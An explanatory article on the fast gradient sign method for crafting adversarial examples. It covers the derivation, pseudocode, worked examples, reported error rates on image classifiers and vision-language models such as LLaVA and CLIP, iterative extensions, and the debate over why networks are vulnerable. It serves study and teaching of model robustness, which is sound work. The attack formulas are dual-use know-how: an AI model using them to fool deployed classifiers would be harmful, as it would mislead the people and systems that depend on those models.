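# The fast gradient sign method for making adversarial examples

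## How does the fast gradient sign method work?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an input to a machine-learning classifier to make the classifier get it wrong. It moves every input value, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, then at Google, published it in December 2014 in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations the following year.

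Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known illustration is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a 2014 Google image classifier that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, labels it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues computed a pattern of plus and minus ones, one for each colour value of each pixel, multiplied it by 0.007 and added it to the photograph. GoogLeNet labels the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two photographs look the same to a person. The pattern alone looks like coloured static, and they report that GoogLeNet labels it "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence. Since "nematode" is the top label, "gibbon" can have at most 8.2% on the pattern alone, so the attack does not work by adding a faint image of a gibbon to the photograph.

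How large a change of 0.007 is depends on the scale of the pixel values. An 8-bit image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and GoogLeNet's software converts these to real numbers before they enter the network. The picture's caption equates 0.007 with the smallest bit of the 8-bit encoding after that conversion. It does not give the converted range, but a range two units wide, such as −1 to 1, would fit, because one step would then be 2/255, or about 0.0078. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, describes the change as smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range and points out that a standard 8-bit PNG file cannot store it. The attack in the picture changes the numbers that enter the network, so someone who could only upload ordinary image files could not deliver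 it in exactly that form.

The picture also shows only one image and one network. It proves that such a change can exist, but measuring how often the method finds one requires experiments on whole test sets.

### Background

GoogLeNet is a function with several million adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a list of input values x and gives each possible label a probability. The confidence figures in the panda picture are the probabilities of the top label. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. For a single image, the usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability. It is close to 0 when the classifier is confidently right and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. A probability of 57.7% for "panda" gives a loss of 0.55. When "gibbon" has 99.3%, at most 0.7% remains for "panda", so the loss is at least 4.96.

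To lower the loss, training uses backpropagation to compute how a tiny change to each weight would affect it, with the image held fixed. Andrej Karpathy's 2015 post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* explains that an attacker can use the same algorithm to compute the effect of a tiny change to each pixel instead, with the weights held fixed. This gives the input gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss changes with each input value. If the entry for a pixel is 3, raising that pixel by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003.

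FGSM in its basic form is a white-box attack because backpropagation requires the model's weights. TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has complete access to the model.

The attacker also needs a limit on the size of the change, because a large enough change could alter what the image shows, and a new label could then be correct. FGSM measures size with the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single input value. With a limit of ε, the attacker may change every value at once, each by up to ε in either direction. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this choice by arguing that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not respond to a change in which every entry is smaller than that.

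In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced a slower predecessor of the method. They discovered that deep networks misclassify images after barely perceptible changes, and named the altered images "adversarial examples". To make one from an image x, they looked for the change r of smallest Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) that made the classifier assign a chosen wrong label l to x + r, with every pixel kept between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they instead minimised c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), where a larger constant c penalises large changes more heavily. For each trial value of c they ran L-BFGS, an optimiser that takes many successive steps and uses recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves. They searched for a value of c at which the classifier gave the result the label l.

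This search found a visually close adversarial example for every image tried, on every network studied. A comparison with random noise on MNIST, a collection of small scans of handwritten digits, indicates that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

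Elsayed and colleagues note that an altered photograph no longer depicts a real scene, so its true class is debatable. To call such a photograph adversarial, they assume that a small change does not affect an image's true class, and they count an output as a mistake when it differs from the label people gave the clean image. The definition of "adversarial" does not require the change to be invisible.

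The 2013 search was slow because each image needed a whole optimisation, repeated for several values of c. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted large numbers of adversarial examples, mainly to train networks on, so their paper replaced the search with a formula.

### Deriving the formula

Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss of a model with weights θ on the input x with correct label y, and let g be the gradient of this loss with respect to the input, evaluated at x. The attacker wants a change η that makes J(θ, x + η, y) as large as possible, with no entry of η larger than ε in absolute value. This is hard for a deep network because J is a complicated function of the input.

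The method replaces J with its linear approximation around x:

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g·η

The term g·η is the dot product, g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ, where n is the number of input values. Since J(θ, x, y) does not depend on η, the attacker only has to maximise the dot product. The budget limits each entry separately, so the problem falls apart into n small problems that do not affect one another. In each, the attacker chooses a number ηᵢ between −ε and ε to make gᵢηᵢ as large as possible. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is ε. If gᵢ is negative, the best choice is −ε. Together these choices are

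η = ε·sign(g)

where the sign function turns positive entries into 1 and negative entries into −1. Each entry contributes ε times the absolute value of gᵢ, so the approximated loss rises by ε times the sum of those absolute values. That sum is the L1 norm of the gradient.

The same result is standard in optimisation theory, where researchers use sign steps to update a network's weights during training. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) states that among all vectors with an L-infinity norm of 1, sign(g) has the largest dot product with g, which equals the L1 norm of g. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) includes the case that the derivation above skipped, where an entry of the gradient is exactly 0. Any change to the corresponding input within the limit then works equally well, so the best step is not unique. Programs usually take the sign of 0 to be 0 and leave the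 corresponding input unchanged.

If the attacker instead had to keep the Euclidean length of η (its L2 norm) below some bound, the best step would point along g itself, so each component of η would be proportional to the matching component of g. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) links ordinary gradient descent to the L2 norm and sign descent to the L-infinity norm.

Suppose g is (0.5, −0.1, 0.02) and each input can change by at most 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale. The sign step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which raises the approximated loss by 0.062. The largest step along g within the same limit is (0.1, −0.02, 0.004), which raises it by only 0.052 because it changes the second and third inputs by much less than the limit allows. If the limit were on Euclidean length instead, a step along g would raise the approximated loss more than the sign step. With the same length as the sign step, it would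 raise the approximated loss by 0.088, but it would change the first input by 0.17, which exceeds the original limit.

The sign pattern therefore results from how the attacker measures the size of the perturbation, and it does not imply that all inputs matter equally to the network. FGSM moves the least influential pixel as far as the most influential one because doing so does not increase the perturbation's size under this measure.

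### The procedure, and how to aim it

In full, the method takes four lines:

```
g     = gradient of J(θ, x, y) with respect to x, with θ fixed
x_adv = x + ε · sign(g)
x_adv = clip(x_adv, lowest pixel value, highest pixel value)
return x_adv
```

The first line takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The third line keeps the result a valid image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the limits as 0 and 255 for an 8-bit image, while TensorFlow's code clips to −1 and 1 because its network takes inputs on that scale. Clipping can only shrink a change, so the change stays within the budget, but it can also weaken the attack. For example, a pixel that is already fully white cannot become brighter, so it contributes nothing if its sign is positive.

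This version pushes the image away from its correct label and leaves the new label to chance. Nobody asked GoogLeNet for a gibbon. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t computes the gradient of the loss for t and steps against it:

x_adv = x − ε·sign(gradient of J(θ, x, t))

The minus sign is there because the aim is now to reduce the loss that the classifier would have if t were correct. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this as a single step of gradient descent towards the valid image within the budget that has the lowest loss for t. The two versions generally differ when there are 1,000 labels, but they coincide when there are only two, since moving away from one label then means moving towards the other.

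Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the method is designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest possible change. While L-BFGS looks for the closest image that has the wrong label, FGSM changes the image by the maximum amount allowed, even if a smaller change would work, and may still fail to produce a wrong label.

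Several variants of the method differ only in how they use the gradient. The "fast gradient value" method uses the raw gradient instead of its sign. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a version that divides the gradient by its Euclidean length is called "Fast Gradient L2". Goodfellow and colleagues also found that rotating the input slightly towards the gradient reliably produces adversarial examples. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software library of attacks, prints the FGSM formula without the sign function. Code that follows the printed formula implements the fast gradient value method instead, which can give very different results.

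### A worked example

Suppose a linear classifier tells threes from sevens in scans of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel's value by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get a score s. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the score into the probability that the image is a three. This model is called logistic regression. Suppose also that every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, and that a clean image of a three has a score of 2, which gives a probability of 88%.

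With ε = 0.25, FGSM changes every pixel by 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, ignoring clipping. A change of that size is visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues, who used the same value on MNIST, note that people can still read such digits without difficulty. The loss rises as the score falls, so the method lowers each pixel that has a positive weight and raises each pixel that has a negative one. Each change takes only 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 off the score, but across 784 pixels the changes add up to 3.92, which brings the score down to −1.92. The probability of a three drops to 13%. An ε of about 0.13 would have been enough to bring it to 50%.

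If a coin toss instead decides the direction for each pixel, each pixel still moves by 0.25 and the change is the same size as before by either norm, but the contributions of plus and minus 0.005 mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.005 × √784 = 0.14, so the score typically ends up between 1.86 and 2.14 and the probability stays between 87% and 89%. About half of all such patterns make the classifier more confident in the right answer. The score would have to fall 14 standard deviations below its average to cross zero. This helps explain why, in the 2013 experiment, even very heavy noise left about half of the digits correctly classified, while faint but well-aimed changes left none.

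FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it changes each pixel by the same amount whether the classifier is confident or unsure. The raw gradient shrinks when the classifier is confident and right, because the loss is then almost flat. At a score of 2, each entry of the input gradient has a size of only about 0.0024, so multiplying the raw gradient by 0.25 would change each pixel by 0.0006 and the score by less than 0.01.

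Goodfellow and colleagues give a general formula for this shift. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, the sign step changes the score by εmn. In the example that is 0.25 × 0.02 × 784 = 3.92. Karpathy does the same calculation in his post with ten inputs and weights of 1 or −1. Changing each input by 0.5 moves the score by 5, from −3 to 2, and raises the probability of the wrong class from 5% to 88%. With so few inputs, each change has to be large, and 0.5 is substantial for inputs whose sizes run from 1 to 5.

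For a fixed ε, the shift in the score grows with the number of inputs, n. Many changes that are individually too small to notice can thus add up to a large effect, and the more inputs there are, the smaller each change can be. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, 192 times as many as the digit. If the weights still had a size of 0.02, an ε of 0.0013 on the 0-to-1 scale would shift the score by the same 3.92. This ε is a third of one step in an 8-bit image.

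This last calculation overstates the attacker's advantage, because it holds m fixed while n grows. In practice, networks with more inputs start training with smaller weights, which keeps the scores from growing with the size of the image. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for many standard designs, at the start of training, the L1 norm of the input gradient grows as the square root of n. Under that rule, the photograph would be about 14 times as sensitive as the digit instead of 192 times, and the budget for the same shift would be about 0.018, or between four and five steps of an 8-bit image. The theorem does not cover trained networks, and training can make the gradient larger or smaller.

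The sign step's advantage over random noise does not depend on this correction. When all weights have the same size, a sign step moves the score by εmn and a random pattern typically moves it by εm√n. The ratio is √n for any m, which is 28 for the digit and 388 for the photograph.

### Where the formula is exact and where it is approximate

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, meaning that no other change within the budget increases the loss more. The score is a linear function of the input, so its gradient is the same everywhere and the sign step lowers the score as far as the budget permits. The loss always rises as the score falls, so the same step also maximizes the loss.

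The linear approximation of the loss can still be far off. In the example, it predicts a rise of 0.47, but the actual rise is 1.93 because the loss curve steepens as the classifier's prediction gets worse. This error is harmless because the method uses the approximation only to choose a direction, and the direction is correct.

With three or more labels, that guarantee fails even for a linear model. The loss then depends on several scores with different weights, and the scores' relative influence shifts as the probabilities change, so the best direction at the start of the step may not be the best at its end.

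Many deep networks consist largely of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes from a course at MIT, observe that such a network is a piecewise linear function of its input, meaning that the space of possible images divides into regions within which every score is exactly linear. A step that changes 150,528 values at once can switch many units on or off and so move the image into regions where the gradient has different signs. FGSM doesn't account for these changes because it computes the gradient only once, at the clean image, before taking the full step.

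The method therefore depends on the gradient at x being a good guide to how the loss changes within the budget, as Mądry and colleagues explain. It is a good guide for a small enough ε, provided the gradient exists and is not zero, but a small step may not cause a misclassification. A larger ε allows a greater increase in loss in principle but makes the gradient less reliable, so the loss after a single step can fall as the budget grows. Iterative attacks address this by dividing the budget into smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one.

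## How often did it fool image classifiers, and does that show they are too linear?

On the small images of 2014, one FGSM step made most of the classifiers tested wrong on roughly nine images in ten or more. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives rates for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories:

| Classifier | Test images | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
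|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 (pixels from 0 to 1) | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 (pixels from 0 to 1) | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 (pixels from 0 to 1) | 99% (1.6% without the attack) | not given |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 (values with a standard deviation of about 0.5) | 87.15% | 96.6% |

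Softmax regression extends logistic regression to more than two labels by computing one linear score per label. A maxout network has several layers, and each of its units outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs.

Random guessing among ten equally common labels would be wrong 90% of the time. The maxout network's error rate on MNIST was about the same, but its average confidence was 97.6%. Softmax regression did worse than guessing, which makes sense for an attack that pushes every image away from its correct label. Logistic regression had only two labels to choose from and was wrong on 99% of images, whereas guessing would be wrong on half.

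An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the pixel range, which would change a photograph heavily. Goodfellow and colleagues considered it fair on MNIST because the digits are almost binary, with each pixel recording either ink or no ink. A pixel at 0 can rise only to 0.25, and a pixel at 1 can fall only to 0.75. Rounding such pixels to the nearer of 0 and 1 would restore the original digit, so the change would not affect a classifier that responded only to whether each pixel had ink.

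### Error rates on ImageNet

The 2014 paper gives no error rate for ImageNet, only the panda example. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, had a top-1 error of 63% to 69% under the attack for ε between 2 and 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. Top-1 error is the share of images whose most probable label is wrong. Inception v3 was already wrong on about 22% of clean images, so the attack did not cause all of these errors.

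In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested FGSM at different values of ε on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Even the smallest ε they tried, 2, roughly halved Inception v3's top-1 accuracy. Accuracy then stayed at about the same level up to an ε of 32 and fell to almost zero by 128. The mistakes can be mild, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another.

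Why did a change sixteen times as large do so little extra damage? Kurakin and colleagues' explanation covers the final fall: FGSM adds noise in proportion to ε, and at high values the noise makes the picture unrecognisable even to people. The plateau before it has more to do with computing the gradient only once. A comparison in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* isolates this. Both attacks in it push the image towards the label that the network considers least likely, one in a single step of size ε and the other in steps of one pixel level, with a new gradient each time. The figures are the top-1 accuracy that remained, starting from about 78%:

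| Attack on Inception v3 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Repeated small steps | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

At an ε of 16, nearly every image had harmful changes within the budget, but the single step missed them for almost a third of the images. The choice of target matters too. When Kurakin and colleagues repeated small steps away from the correct label instead, accuracy at the same ε fell only to 25.9%.

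### Newer models

Outside researchers can run white-box FGSM only on models whose weights they can obtain. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) reports that FGSM cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, from 80.10% to 52.46%, and that of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, from 80.00% to 46.78%. The changes to the images were large. The attacked images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 14 decibels, which by the usual formula means a typical pixel change of nearly a fifth of the full range.

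Results for vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words, are mixed. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, applied FGSM to the images shown to LLaVA-1.5-7b. Its accuracy fell from 52% to 39% on TextCaps, a set of photographs containing text, but rose from 58% to 64% on CUB, a set of bird photographs. The rise is probably due to chance. All the CUB accuracies are even percentages, which suggests a test of 50 questions, and in a test of that size the rise amounts to three more correct answers.

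A model that loses little accuracy under FGSM can still be vulnerable to small changes. *FPT-Noise* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, against projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative form of FGSM. Ten steps of PGD with an ε of 1/255 of the pixel range cut CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.12% to 0.74%.

Susceptibility also varies considerably between models. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), attacks designed to produce a particular output succeeded about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision and more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) found in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* that Llama 3.2 Vision lost less accuracy under PGD than LLaVA-1.5-13B, although Llama was less accurate to begin with.

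### The case for linearity

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested in 2013 that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks creates adversarial examples, and that these sit in tiny pockets scattered through the space of images, each improbable but with one close to every image. Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the reverse, that networks respond to small changes too much like linear functions of many inputs, in which tiny aligned changes add up to the εmn shift. They pointed out that designers deliberately choose nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train. If this linear explanation is right, an attack derived from a linear approximation should work on deep networks, and the fast gradient sign method did work on them.

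Fooling a classifier with a gradient step at a small ε does not show that the network is unusually linear, because any smooth function is close to linear over a short enough distance. Whether it is unusually linear depends on how far the straight-line behaviour extends.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by moving one MNIST image of a 4 along the FGSM direction through a range of negative and positive ε. They plotted a maxout network's ten scores, before conversion to probabilities, against ε. The scores formed straight segments, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. Along that line, at least, the adversarial examples filled a continuous stretch, which is evidence against the idea that they lie in tiny pockets. A maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so the segments had to be straight. Their length is informative, but the plot shows it for only one image.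 On ImageNet, however, accuracy under the one-step attack above rose from 27.2% to 29.5% as ε went from 8 to 16, so a longer step in the same direction restored the correct label for some images.

A second line of evidence came from a radial basis function (RBF) network, a model that is far from linear. It gives a class a high probability only near a stored centre, and the probability falls with distance in every direction. Under FGSM with an ε of 0.25, a shallow RBF network was wrong on 55.4% of MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Confidence can fall below 10% because the network estimates each class's probability separately, so the ten need not add up to 100%. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks "naturally immune" in the sense that their confidence is low when they are wrong.

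The comparison fits the linear explanation, but the attack is built on a linear approximation, so it is least suited to a model that is not linear. Part of the difference between 55.4% and 89.4% may reflect a poor attack rather than a resistant model. RBF units also generalise badly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper networks with enough of this curvature to resist the attack, every one had high error on its training set.

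In the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues extended the argument to random noise. They fed 10,000 noise images to classifiers trained on MNIST and counted a mistake whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 50%. A maxout network made this mistake on 98.35% of the images, softmax regression on 59.8% and the RBF network on none. A linear score keeps growing with distance from the training data. This explains why the RBF network differs from the other two, but not why the maxout network did so much worse than softmax regression, whose scores are exactly linear.

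Two further experiments tested rival explanations. If adversarial examples came from the quirks of individual networks, averaging many networks should remove them. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve maxout networks trained from different random starting points. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of examples designed against all twelve and 87.9% of examples designed against just one. If adversarial examples instead came from training networks only to tell classes apart, a model that also learns what digits look like should resist them. The researchers tested a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, and its error rate rose from 0.88% on clean digits to 97.5% on adversarial ones. Both results count against the rival explanations, although the second experiment covers only one generative model.

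Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same data all come to resemble the same linear classifier. Their most distinctive prediction is that these networks should therefore give an altered image the same wrong label. They made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and tested them on softmax regression and the RBF network. When softmax regression and the maxout network both misclassified an example, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure for the RBF network and the maxout network was 54.3%.

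The linear model's higher agreement supports the proposal. But even the RBF network's mistakes matched far more often than the 11% or so expected from picking at random among the nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour. Another possible reason is that some digits look alike, so almost any classifier may mistake a damaged 4 for a 9. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour is a major cause of shared mistakes, but acknowledged that it does not explain all of them.

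### Is linearity enough?

The 2014 paper's strongest claim is that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces "is sufficient to cause adversarial examples". Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed this on three grounds in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*.

Tanay and Griffin first objected that although the shift εmn grows with the number of inputs, the score of the clean image does too, if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The shift then stays the same size relative to the score. To test this, they enlarged the threes and sevens of MNIST from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, added a little noise, and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took a change with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over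 the pixels, both changes come to 0.16 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 1, so the attack was no less visible with 51 times as many inputs.

The experiment shows that extra inputs do not by themselves make a classifier more fragile, but it doesn't rule out that they sometimes do. Each new pixel in an enlarged digit nearly copies its neighbours, so the pixels' contributions to the clean score reinforce one another, just as the contributions from the attacker's change do. In a network with random weights, most of the contributions to the clean score cancel, as they do for a coin-toss pattern, so the effect of an aligned change grows faster than the clean score as inputs are added.

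They also built a counterexample from two classes of 100 × 100 images in which the left half is random noise and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half from black through grey towards white, and people would then agree that the class has changed. The classifier is exactly linear and has 10,000 inputs, yet it has no adversarial examples. This refutes the claim that linearity in high dimensions is sufficient to produce them, but it is consistent with a more careful sentence in the same 2014 paper, that a linear model "can have adversarial examples if its input has sufficient dimensionality".

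The last objection was that linear models and deep networks fail in different ways. The change that fools a linear classifier on MNIST is visible and, according to Tanay and Griffin, looks like an average three with an average seven subtracted. The change to the panda is invisible and looks like static. A theory of why linear models fail may therefore not explain why deep networks do.

### Why some directions are sensitive

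The half-black images show that linearity allows small changes to add up but does not determine which changes the classifier responds to. Three later accounts address this gap. None of them requires a network to be strongly nonlinear, so they contradict the claim that linearity is sufficient, but not the claim that networks are locally linear.

In Tanay and Griffin's own account, real images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A classifier's boundary has to cross the sheet between the classes, but training does little to determine the angle. A boundary tilted close to the sheet can classify real images just as well, but a short step off the sheet is then enough to cross the boundary.

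Tanay and Griffin worked this out for linear classifiers. Suppose the data have a variance of 1 along a useful direction and 0.000001 along another. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle towards the second direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of the images, but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical image. On this view, the sensitive directions are those in which real images hardly vary. They found that weak regularisation, meaning little restraint on how closely the classifier fits its training data, allowed such tilting, and that stronger regularisation reduced it. For deep networks, the account is intuitive but unproven, and it fits poorly with Goodfellow and colleagues' report that general-purpose regularisers such as dropout did not significantly reduce vulnerability.

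Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the sensitive directions carry real information. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, summarises their view as saying that models rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help predict a clean image's label but that a small change can destroy. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, list the experiment behind this view among the facts any theory must explain. Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a model mislabelled them, then trained a model on the altered images with those wrong labels. The resulting model classified clean images correctly. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, training on them should have taught it nothing useful about the classes. This account also offers a different explanation for the shared mistakes of 2014, because models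 trained on the same data can pick up the same fragile patterns whether or not they resemble a common linear classifier.

The third account concerns features inside the network. Researchers often describe a layer's activity as a sum of features, each with its own direction. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and activating one feature slightly activates others. An attacker can therefore make a target feature appear to rise by slightly raising many features that overlap with it. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.05 and each rises by 0.1, the target appears to rise by 0.5. This applies the reasoning behind εmn to internal features instead of pixels.

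Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer in the data, the networks packed in more of them and became more vulnerable, apart from a dip in vulnerability where features paired off in opposite directions. In ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet, they could not set the amount of superposition, so they relied on indirect measures, including the number of features active in an image. FGSM images activated 28% more features than clean images in the first layer. In the last stage, close to where the network computes its label, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, but FGSM images activated only 2% more, so FGSM did not produce the expected surge there.

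Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the effect of superposition separately from that of linearity. Their network had two purely linear layers and an artificial task in which each group of inputs is evidence for one class and the class with the largest total is correct. The true class of an altered input can therefore be found by addition, without human judgement. When the middle layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, attacks succeeded. When it had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Both networks were linear, so linearity cannot explain the difference.

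Stevinson and colleagues also found that attacks carried over to a separately trained network 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated, and 98% of the time when strong correlations forced both networks to arrange their features alike. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, overlap between the directions for different classes predicted an attack's side effects on uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer before the output had 2 dimensions. With 10 dimensions for the 10 classes, the correlation was 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. The researchers therefore call superposition a sufficient but not necessary cause, and describe their work as refining the linear explanation. In their account, linearity makes gradient attacks possible, and the arrangement of features determines which directions are sensitive.

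Elimadi tried to connect superposition with fragile features, using small networks like Gorton and Lewis's. The data had 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and networks trained on adversarial examples stopped representing the 70 weak ones and no others. The design made that outcome likely, because a weak feature never exceeded 0.2, while the attacker could change an input by up to 10% of an average input's length, or roughly 1, which is enough to erase any weak feature.

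## Why is it still a baseline attack and a teaching example?

Later attacks fool models on more images than FGSM does at the same ε, but researchers still report FGSM results and lecturers still begin with it. This is partly because FGSM needs only one gradient computation per image, while the later attacks need anywhere from a few to several thousand. It is also easy to reproduce. Once the attacker has chosen ε, there is no step size, random start or stopping rule to set, so two researchers who attack the same model with the same images should get the same result. The panda picture also shows the idea at a glance, which is why most of the tutorials below open with it.

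### In the classroom

The method was soon being taught in university courses. Patterson's slides for a 2015 course at the University of Toronto, *Adversarial Examples*, introduced it by contrast with training, as Karpathy's post did. Patterson wanted a change just smaller than one step of an 8-bit pixel, which he took to be 1/2⁷. That is about 0.008, but the slides mistakenly give 0.08 and set ε to 0.07, ten times the value in the panda picture.

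Two software tutorials show how easily such mistakes arise. Programs usually rescale an image before it enters the network by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), the official tutorial for the PyTorch library, computes the gradient on the rescaled image but adds the change to the original one. This works because dividing by a positive number does not change a sign. *Tutorial 10* in the University of Amsterdam's UvA DL Notebooks adds the change to the rescaled image instead, so its ε of 0.02 is about 1 level out of 255. On a 0-to-1 pixel scale, the same ε would be about 5 levels. A student who codes both versions learns why ε needs a stated scale.

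The exercises also let students measure how much the attack reduces accuracy. Inkawhich attacks a small MNIST network at seven values of ε on a 0-to-1 scale. Accuracy falls from 99.1% on clean digits to 96.1% at 0.05, 48.6% at 0.2 and 14.1% at 0.3. The changes to the images start to be noticeable at 0.15. In the Amsterdam notebook, changing each pixel by about one intensity level raises the top-1 error of ResNet-34, an ImageNet classifier, from 19.1% to 93.6%.

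Courses now tend to present FGSM as the first step towards something stronger. National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning HW10 Adversarial Attack* (2021) asks students to write FGSM from scratch and then improve on it. They attack a hidden model through substitute models they choose, using 200 CIFAR-10 images and an ε of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The easiest target is to cut the hidden model's accuracy to 65%, and the hint is to use FGSM. The harder targets are 38%, with an iterative version, and 18% and 5%, with attacks on several substitutes at once. Shafi (2026), in *Advanced Topics 2*, slides for a machine-learning course, teaches the formula, calls it "often too weak" and immediately moves on to PGD.

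### From one step to many

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced the basic iterative method in 2016 as a direct extension of FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues start from the clean image x and repeat the following update:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α·sign(gₜ))

Here gₜ is the gradient of the loss at the current image xₜ, and α is a step size smaller than ε. The clip function keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. The rule becomes FGSM when there is a single step and α equals ε. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-loss attack and regularized attack*, derives both the single and the repeated step by maximising a linear approximation of the loss, but in the repeated version each approximation is centred on the latest image.

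When the loss curves, FGSM can raise it much less than the linear approximation predicts. Suppose an image has only two inputs, the attacker may change each by up to 0.3, and changes of a and b raise the loss by a + 0.5b − 4ab. At the clean image the gradient is (1, 0.5), so FGSM raises both inputs by 0.3. The linear approximation predicts a rise of 0.45, but the −4ab term subtracts 0.36, so the loss rises by only 0.09.

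An iterative attack with steps of 0.1 also begins by raising both inputs. After two steps the gradient is (0.2, −0.3), so the attack starts to lower the second input while the first continues to its limit. After seven steps it reaches a = 0.3 and b = −0.3, where the loss has risen by 0.51, the most that the budget allows. Three steps would be enough to move an input from its starting value to the edge of the budget, but this attack needs more because it first raises the second input and then has to lower it.

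The number of steps therefore matters. Kurakin and colleagues limited it to save computing time. With an ε of 16, they took 20 steps of one pixel level each, so a pixel that rose in the first three steps could no longer reach the lower limit of its allowed range.

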